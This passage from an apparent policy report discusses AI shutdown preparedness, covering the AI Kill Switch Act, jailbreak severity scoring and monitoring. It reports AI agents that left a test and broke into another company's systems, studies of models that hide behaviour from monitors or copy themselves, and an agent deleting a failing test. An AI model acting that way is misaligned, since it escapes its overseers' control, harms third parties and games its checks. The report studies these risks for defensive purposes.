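The table compares what happened in June with the arrangements that developers and officials have announced. The unpublished framework may fill some of the gaps.

| What a plan needs | June 2026 | Announced by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named contacts | Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary | CAISI is industry's "primary point of contact" for testing; Anthropic is setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports at all hours |
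| A trigger | None, so the two sides argued about the danger | A draft scale for jailbreaks |
| A deadline | 90 minutes, set that afternoon | None |
| Drills | None known | None |
| Instructions for resellers | Anthropic contacted AWS after the order arrived | None |
| Terms for a return | More than two weeks of negotiation | Commitments from Anthropic alone |

Much of this would take little to arrange. Each developer and reseller could give officials the phone number of a duty officer who can restrict a model without the chief executive's approval. In June, duty officers on each side could have started comparing evidence on the Thursday night instead of Friday.

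A drill could use a harmless test model. The developer would put it on every platform that sells its models, order its removal, and record when the last request to it succeeded. The developer could also search its own machines for leftover copies, since OpenAI took ten days to find the last known version of its prototype in July. A drill would reveal wrong phone numbers and missing permissions, but even a successful one would not prove that the company could withdraw a model with millions of users.

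Deadlines are harder to set because the right one depends on the danger. Companies could agree to several, perhaps an hour to suspend one account and a day to withdraw a model from every reseller. California has already set time limits of this kind for driverless cars.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic's draft scale is an attempt to define an agreed trigger. The current version scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the jailbreak Amazon found.

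| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It helps even experts work much faster than existing tools would | Low on Anthropic's evidence, since weaker models found the same flaws |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low on Anthropic's evidence, since it unlocked one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | Not publicly known |
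| Discoverability | The technique is widely known | Unclear: specialists found it, but within two days of release |

Officials would probably have disputed the first two scores, but the scale would have given both sides something specific to test, namely whether other models could do the same things. Anthropic ran that test only after the shutdown.

The published proposal does not explain how to combine the scores. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3. One jailbreak gives attackers powerful new abilities, covers many tasks and works immediately, but only its discoverer knows it, so it scores 3, 3, 3 and 0. Another is just as broad and easy, and everybody knows it, but it gives attackers no new abilities, so it scores 0, 3, 3 and 3. Both total 9, but only the first would become an emergency, as soon as somebody posted it online. A sensible rule would put capability gain first and treat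 a low discoverability score as time to fix the problem, not as a reason to ignore it.

Anthropic has described how it would respond to only the most severe jailbreaks. It would start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, but a government would want to act before then. The proposal also does not settle who makes the final decision on a score, which was the main disagreement in June.

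Even a finished scale would cover only cases where people get past a model's safeguards. It would not apply to agents that break into other companies' systems without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### The NSA's request to stop code-breaking research

More recently, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their internal research was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

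Accounts of what happened next rely on anonymous sources. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, said all three companies had paused. Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google's research had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether every company had complied.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

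The companies also did not mention a pause or a request from the NSA. But they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like an objection to a pause.

If the reports are right, three rival companies stopped work in response to a request, without a published legal order. It probably helped that the companies had warned of the danger themselves. In June, when Anthropic thought officials were exaggerating the danger, a request was not enough. A voluntary request is therefore most likely to fail when the company and the government disagree about the danger, and an emergency plan has to work in that situation too.

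Voluntary pauses are also hard for outsiders to check. Nobody has published what each company stopped, when, or what would let it resume. VandeHei reports that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He still thinks the handling of the encryption problem looks smart.

The NSA is now considering firmer rules, according to the Reuters report. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, and the agency might see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances would cause trouble for companies with many foreign researchers, as the Fable 5 order did.

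OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research instead. One source said the pause had lost Anthropic nearly two months of work, and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind. If the gap is the same in cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of that lead.

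### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. The bill has not become law. Lieu has called for Congress to pass it in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so if this one does not pass by early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

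Lieu's office published a draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 13 July. It would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider a graduated scheme that includes slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup. These measures closely resemble the deployment corrections that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023.

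The duties would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing.
- It makes the system available to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

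If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, $100 million would pay for 50 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for 83 days. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that.

The revenue condition may have a loophole. If "such technology" means one particular model, a new model would be exempt until the year after it earned $500 million, as Fable 5 would have been in June. The sponsors presumably meant the phrase to cover all of a company's large models together, but the text should make this clear.

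The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
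- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its faults.

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. As soon as practicable, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Preserving the weights would help investigators and let the company restore the model if officials had made a mistake.

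CISA would then have to verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site or examining operating records. None of the voluntary arrangements announced so far includes such a check. But CISA would check only whether the company had complied, so the harm could continue if thieves had taken a copy of the weights.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered, and the text sets no expiry date for it. Customers who lost access to the model would have no right to appeal.

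Breaking the emergency provisions could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company that only just met the revenue condition, 25 days of the higher fine would equal a year's revenue from the technology. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could keep its model online, pay the fine and still have money left. The Attorney General could sue for a court order against such a company.

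Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a routine check, but a company whose switch failed during an emergency might also escape a fine by repairing it in that time. The bill does not specify drills that would find such defects sooner, though the Secretary could perhaps require them in the detailed rules.

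### Three cases under the bill

The AI Kill Switch Act's sponsors wrote that it addresses the problems behind both the Fable 5 shutdown and the Hugging Face attack (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). But as drafted, the bill might not have allowed an emergency order in either case.

Anthropic would probably have met the three conditions in June, if the revenue condition covers all its models. But the Fable 5 jailbreak fits none of the four kinds of incident. People had bypassed the safeguards, the model had not hidden anything, and nobody had reported any harm. Amazon's researchers were also testing the model at the time. An official could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but then almost any successful jailbreak would count as a loss of control.

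If a criminal had used the jailbreak to cause $100 million of damage, that might have counted as the second kind of incident, but only after the damage was done. Supporters describe a more preventive power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, said the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The Act refers to credible risk in its rules on what companies must be able to do, but the government can issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred.

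The bill also would not change export control law. Commerce could still send another private letter, so passing the bill would not by itself end the improvisation critics complained about in June.

In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that the company had not intended, on computers it did not own. But the bill's exception for testing might apply, because the agents were taking part in a test when they escaped. The government could argue that the red-teaming ended when they left the controlled environment, and OpenAI could answer that this was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could remove this ambiguity by ending the exception when a system reaches computers outside the test. The bill might also not cover the prototype that did most of the damage because, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had never offered it to anyone.

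Even with that change, nobody could have sent OpenAI an order before knowing that the agents were OpenAI's. The bill's reporting duty might have helped, but a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the alarm of 27 June had started that period, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents got into Hugging Face's own systems.

The Act would do little to stop open-weight models. A company that published weights without running a paid service would probably not meet the Act's conditions, and a company in China might ignore an order. An American cloud provider that sold access to the model could be covered if it earned enough from those sales, and the Secretary could then order it to stop, but downloaded copies would keep running.

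The Secretary must consider how developers make weights available when updating the definitions, so a later rule could include more publishers. But publishers cannot stop inference on other people's computers. If a rule required that ability, an American company could comply only by not publishing its largest models. Congress might decide this was worthwhile because anyone can do so little about copies after release, but it should decide openly rather than leave the matter to a definition. Lieu said in August that the urgency came from closed models that were already hacking other companies.

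### Powers in other places

The European Union has a broader power on paper. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission does not have to wait for deaths or a set amount of damage. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which could lead to a better remedy but is unsuited to an emergency that unfolds within hours.

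American states have focused on incident reporting. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days, which looks slow by comparison, especially since the incidents it covers include a system resisting shutdown.

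China has added AI to its existing emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines for generative AI services, issued that September, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases that China uses for other disasters: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. Companies therefore have a common vocabulary for incidents, which Anthropic and the US government lacked in June.

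These plans also have gaps. The 2026 paper finds that China's measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. It recommends that developers decide in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger stricter precautions. China requires providers of many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before release, so its officials should at least know which provider to contact.

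### Who should hold the switch

Supporters of the American bill argue that the ability to shut down AI systems is too important to leave to voluntary promises. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that customers will trust AI with more valuable work if its developer can stop it, just as drivers go faster in cars with good brakes.

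However, companies can update voluntary arrangements quickly, and they may share more with officials who cannot punish them. If reporting an incident could lead to a shutdown, a company might look less hard for incidents. The bill reduces this problem by keeping reports confidential and having the Secretary consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. But voluntary arrangements are less voluntary than they look when Commerce can reimpose export controls, and a company with worse relations with the government may get worse terms. Anthropic has called for laws that apply equally to every leading developer.

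Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would send a shutdown order to the company, whose staff would carry it out, so officials would have no direct control over the model. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues that a kill switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A switch that disabled a model used by hospitals and utilities would certainly attract hackers. But the leading developers can already withdraw their hosted models, so the added risk seems modest unless a later rule requires direct government access.

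Misuse by officials is a more serious worry. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control sets no minimum level of harm. A programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. With millions of users, such incidents probably happen every day, so an administration hostile to a company could nearly always find one to cite. The order would have to be proportionate, but the company could dispute that only after complying.

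The choice of agency matters for the same reason. Homeland Security already works with the operators of power grids and other infrastructure that a shutdown could disrupt. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models, but much of its work is secret and it has its own interest in code-breaking. Commerce has the most experience restricting models, but its record prompted five Democratic senators to write to the administration in August. Spencer Fane reports that they asked which agencies make these decisions, what standard they use, and how a company can challenge a decision.

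Requiring a judge's approval before any shutdown would prevent some abuse, but the delay could be dangerous. Congress could instead let the Secretary act immediately and have the order expire after perhaps three days unless a court extends it. American courts already act this quickly when they grant temporary restraining orders, as one did in Microsoft's case against sellers of fraudulent certificates. Officials would have to show their evidence within days, whereas they never had to show it publicly over Fable 5.

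Congress could also separate the duty to maintain a working switch from the government's power to order its use. The duty is much harder to abuse, and a company would benefit from it even if no official ever ordered a shutdown. The duty would be even more useful if companies had to test the switch every year, including at their resellers, and report how long the shutdown took.

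## Whether safety strategy can count on stopping a system after release

A developer with a well-tested switch could keep it for the faults that its tests missed. It could also test less and release models sooner, because it expects to withdraw any that turn out to be dangerous. Few people openly defend releasing models that way, but it follows from four claims that people do make:

- Some dangers appear only when people use a system, so testing cannot find them all.
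- Monitoring will reveal those dangers in time.
- Somebody can then stop the system.
- The harm done in the meantime is tolerable.

### Dangers that appear only in use

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of learning about safety from how released models are used. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it does not assume that theory alone can predict every problem. It prefers "iterative deployment", releasing gradually stronger models and studying what happens to each. Its earlier review of two years of outside access to its models found that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

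OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited number of staff inside the company used a model built to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole task, and then restored limited access.

But OpenAI found these failures without releasing the model to the public. Some dangers that appear only in use will appear in a small trial, where the system is easy to withdraw and few people depend on it. The claim is also only a reason to want an off switch, not evidence that one would work.

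### Whether monitoring gives enough warning

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, argues for early detection. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually and proposes a scale of warnings. At level 2, isolated incidents appear in systems already in use. At level 4, incidents are widespread and there is measurable harm or evidence that a system is hiding its behaviour. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

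Warning signs emerged gradually before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Staff saw unauthorised communication in May and internet access in June, but let the tests continue. So the institute may be right about how such problems develop, but officials could still act too late. A system that hides its behaviour well might also appear to skip the early levels.

Monitoring is getting harder, too. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at Britain's AISI drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might weaken. AISI then used its tests of new models to track the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as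 Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that developers tightened their controls after the summer's incidents but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. It judges loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Most of the studies used artificial settings, so their results may not carry over to real use. The paper recommends monitoring systems after release but calls this insufficient for the most severe cases, because people might be unable to detect, trace or recover from them.

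### RAND's study of emergency preparedness

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines what governments and developers would need for detection, escalation and containment in such an emergency. Escalation means getting a warning to people who can order an emergency response.

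They found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing the risk and did not agree on its warning signs. Detection depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, and outsiders did little checking. Models may behave differently in tests than in use, and people can alter open models without being monitored.

They found that companies' safety frameworks handled escalation differently and that no clear threshold existed for declaring an emergency. They concluded that firewalls, malware detection and similar tools are essential for containment but may not be enough. Containment could fail if an AI system gained significant control over resources before anyone noticed.

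The finding on escalation has held up well. Eleven months after RAND published it, OpenAI's responders correctly traced an alarm to a test but had no rule requiring them to stop the test. The finding on containment is harder to judge because it mostly concerns systems more capable than those that have escaped so far.

Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write clear escalation procedures and rehearse them, and that governments consider requiring incident reports and protect employees who raise concerns. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers part of what they recommended, but it applies only within OpenAI.

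In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played members of the US National Security Council responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who was behind the attack before they could settle on an international response. According to RAND, it took about a week of game time to attribute the attack to uncontrolled agents, similar to the week or more it took to link the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes later exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Such exercises give officials practice at making decisions, but do not test whether anyone can carry out those decisions.

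### Systems that run in many places

President Trump made the most confident claim that someone can stop a dangerous system. He said in September 2026 that people will "always have something to stop them", according to Axios.

Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of RAND as saying that cutting off a system in one known place is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far, but calls a global shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do".

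Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could be built to stop unless an authorised message arrived every minute. Officials could then stop a system without the help of its operator, who might be asleep or unwilling. But chips already in use would need some other control, and anyone who blocked the message could shut down every hospital and bank that relied on the new chips.

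Copies are a bigger obstacle. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that if an AI system spread a computer worm, responders would have to interrupt all the copies at once, "device by device by device" (*Debate over potential dangers*, AFP, republished by RTL Today, 2026). Published weights create a similar problem even if the model never copies itself, because people make the copies.

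Recent tests suggest that models can make copies too. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that several models broke into vulnerable computers and installed working copies that could do the same again. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) found that most of the flagship models it tested could write what they needed to replicate themselves, while the small ones run locally could not. These results are newer than the evidence that Uuk and colleagues assessed, which covered systems up to mid-2025 and included two conflicting studies of replication. The new tests show that models can copy themselves, but not how long a copy would last if defenders were looking for it.

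Speed would matter in stopping a system that can copy itself. Suppose one copy escapes and the number doubles every six hours. After two days there are 256 copies, and after three days 4,096. If responders remove 90 per cent of them at once but then do nothing more, about 410 remain, and the number is back to 4,096 in roughly 20 hours. To shrink the population, responders would have to keep removing more than half the copies every six hours.

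Real growth would probably be slower, because a capable model needs powerful chips and would run out of poorly defended machines that have them. Responders could also fix the flaw the model used to spread. But they would have to fix it on computers whose owners they may not know, possibly while the system was working against them.

### Hesitation to use the switch

Even a developer that can stop its model may not want to. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", because a shutdown costs the company money and helps its competitors.

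Shutting down a model becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it. Papernot warned that cutting off computing power would also stop legitimate services, at an "enormous" cost. The AFP report also cites Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, who considers this growing dependence a more concrete risk than AI developing a will of its own.

The Fable 5 shutdown is weak evidence of how governments would stop a harmful AI system already in use, because the model had been on sale for only three days and customers could return to an older one. Shutting down a model that hospitals had used for two years would be much harder. Officials might reasonably wait for better evidence, and the harm would continue while they waited.

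Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School thinks companies need to decide beforehand how they will respond. That should reduce hesitation, since an engineer following an agreed rule doesn't have to weigh a possible disaster against lost revenue on the spot. But a rule doesn't make the shutdown less costly, so someone also has to arrange fallbacks.

### Harm done before the shutdown

OpenAI has argued that gradual releases help society "better understand and adapt to these systems", in a passage quoted in the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The argument assumes that each model causes only limited harm before people learn to deal with it. Mowshowitz objects in the essay that AI is improving exponentially and that safeguards can stop working from one model to the next. A company that waits for visible harm before tightening its precautions will therefore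 respond too late.

How much a faster shutdown helps depends on the harm. If a model helps a fraudster rob 20 people a day, stopping it after five days instead of ten spares 100 people. If copies are doubling, a delay allows far more harm. If a model gives a terrorist a usable plan for a weapon in its first hour, the terrorist will still have the plan after the model is withdrawn that afternoon.

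Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has opposed calls to slow AI development and argued that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards, according to RTL Today. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, and it can compensate someone who lost money. It works much less well for mass deaths or for damage greater than the company could pay for.

The harm a system does before it is stopped may therefore be tolerable for fraud but not for weapons, even with the same model and the same way of shutting it down. A developer would have to judge this for each dangerous ability before release.

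### Testing, secure weights and adaptation

Testing more before release would reduce the number of emergencies, but a system can also do harm during a test if it is not contained. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, and by 1 October had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers therefore also need a working way to shut a system down. A staged release, which gives a few people access before the full launch, would catch some dangers that appear only in use and limit how many people are exposed to them.

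Protecting a model's weights from theft is at least as important for anyone relying on withdrawal, because stolen copies would keep running. Somani and colleagues recommend stronger protection, but it would not stop criminals from using the model through ordinary accounts or a rival from later publishing an equally capable one.

Other researchers assume that dangerous abilities will spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper. The computing power to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments cannot supervise an ever-growing number of small developers, and the researchers think trying to would be undesirable.

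One proposal is "adaptation", meaning changes elsewhere in society that reduce the damage from an ability people already have. To protect a power grid, for example, governments could make attacks harder or riskier through better detection and international prosecution. Grid operators could use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so that attacks are less likely to succeed. Hospitals could keep backup power, and cities could rehearse restarting the grid, so that a successful attack does less harm.

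Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar argument about time in her post *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She says the best models become more expensive to build, while any fixed level of ability becomes cheaper to copy. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

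Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. She argues that governments should use this time to prepare, for instance by helping infrastructure operators improve their security or by stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. She supports modest delays in publishing new abilities because they lengthen the buffer, but opposes trying to permanently stop them from spreading. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of costly effort, and was somewhat enforceable only because those weapons need enriched uranium.

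But the buffer can be short. Open models recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, and a hospital may need longer than that to replace old software. Toner acknowledges that rapid progress could overwhelm her approach. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and that some damage may become irreversible before institutions respond.

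People who also want shutdown powers can accept most of this. Bernardi and colleagues themselves describe adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and a government that can withdraw a hosted model gives defenders some protection while they prepare. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". It calls for the capacity to respond to incidents, and also for immediate investment in resilience because no response would restore control in the impossible cases.

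Toner says her argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* extends it to them. Defences that could stop even a superintelligent attacker would help against both an escaped system and a human group with a powerful model. It is very uncertain whether such defences are possible, and in ordinary adaptation people have never faced an opponent that could study their defences faster than they could improve them.

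Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that if damaging AI incidents become a permanent feature of life, a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how well it absorbs them. A hospital with a good backup recovers faster from an attack and can also tolerate the shutdown of the model it was using, so adaptation makes shutdowns less disruptive.

### Whether a switch encourages riskier releases

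People sometimes take more risk when they have a safety device. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act used a version of this argument in the Act's favour, saying that good brakes let drivers go faster. A developer that believed it could withdraw any bad model might likewise spend less time testing.

There is little public evidence for this, and it is indirect. President Trump's remark shows that a senior decision-maker holds the belief, but not that it changed a decision. Anthropic released Fable 5 expecting some jailbreaks to succeed and planned to detect and stop attacks one by one, so it relied partly on responding after release. But it also gave the model its strongest safeguards. OpenAI's managers released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite colleagues' doubts, but published accounts attribute that decision to good test results, not to confidence that the company could roll the model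 back.

The opposite effect may also occur, because a withdrawal is embarrassing and expensive, and a company that practises one will learn how much it costs. OpenAI paused its long-running model during a trial, which shows that a developer can also use a switch cautiously.

The worst kind of kill switch would be one that is technically easy to use but would hurt the company's business. A company might count on the switch when deciding to release a model, then hesitate to use it once customers depended on that model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that lawmakers may need to make kill switches compulsory and let outsiders check them (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*). An outside check would show whether a switch works, but not whether the company would be willing to use it. Regulators could also ask any developer that cites withdrawal as a safeguard to state how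 long its last shutdown drill took, what harm could occur in that time, and who can order the shutdown.

### Three kinds of danger compared

How far a strategy can count on stopping a system depends mainly on where the model runs and who wants it to keep running.

| | Criminal using a hosted model | Criminal using open weights | Autonomous system outside its developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
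| Likely first sign | Suspicious requests, or an attack | An attack | An attack or unusual activity, perhaps with falsified records |
| Who can stop it | Developer or reseller | Whoever controls each machine | Developer, if the model still runs on its servers; otherwise the owner of every machine it uses |
| What remains afterwards | Stolen data and other models | Saved copies | Stolen credentials and perhaps hidden copies |
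| Most useful preparation | Monitoring and tested shutdowns | Testing before publication, then adaptation | Isolation, secure weights and fast tracing |

For a hosted model, withdrawal is a reasonable safeguard against harms that build up over days. Anthropic could ban the accounts behind an espionage campaign as it found them, although the victims still had to remove the intruders. Withdrawal is a poor safeguard against an answer that is dangerous the first time the model gives it, so the developer has to prevent such answers before release.

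A developer can't control a model's weights after publishing them. It might be willing to release a hosted model because it could correct mistakes later, but that reason doesn't apply to publishing the same model's weights.

Shutting down a developer's servers stops an autonomous system only if no copies of the model are running elsewhere. OpenAI's agents acted on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI was still running the model and could stop it once it knew what they were doing. If the agents had copied the weights to other machines, shutting down OpenAI's servers would have left those copies running.

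*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Uuk et al., 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, grades loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. Its middle category, "bounded" loss of control, covers harm that is severe but fairly easy to interrupt, while "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. An off switch is valuable in bounded cases. But an agent that obtains its own weights and somewhere to run them could move an incident from bounded to strict within minutes. A developer that counts on switching an agent off therefore has to keep the weights out of its reach.
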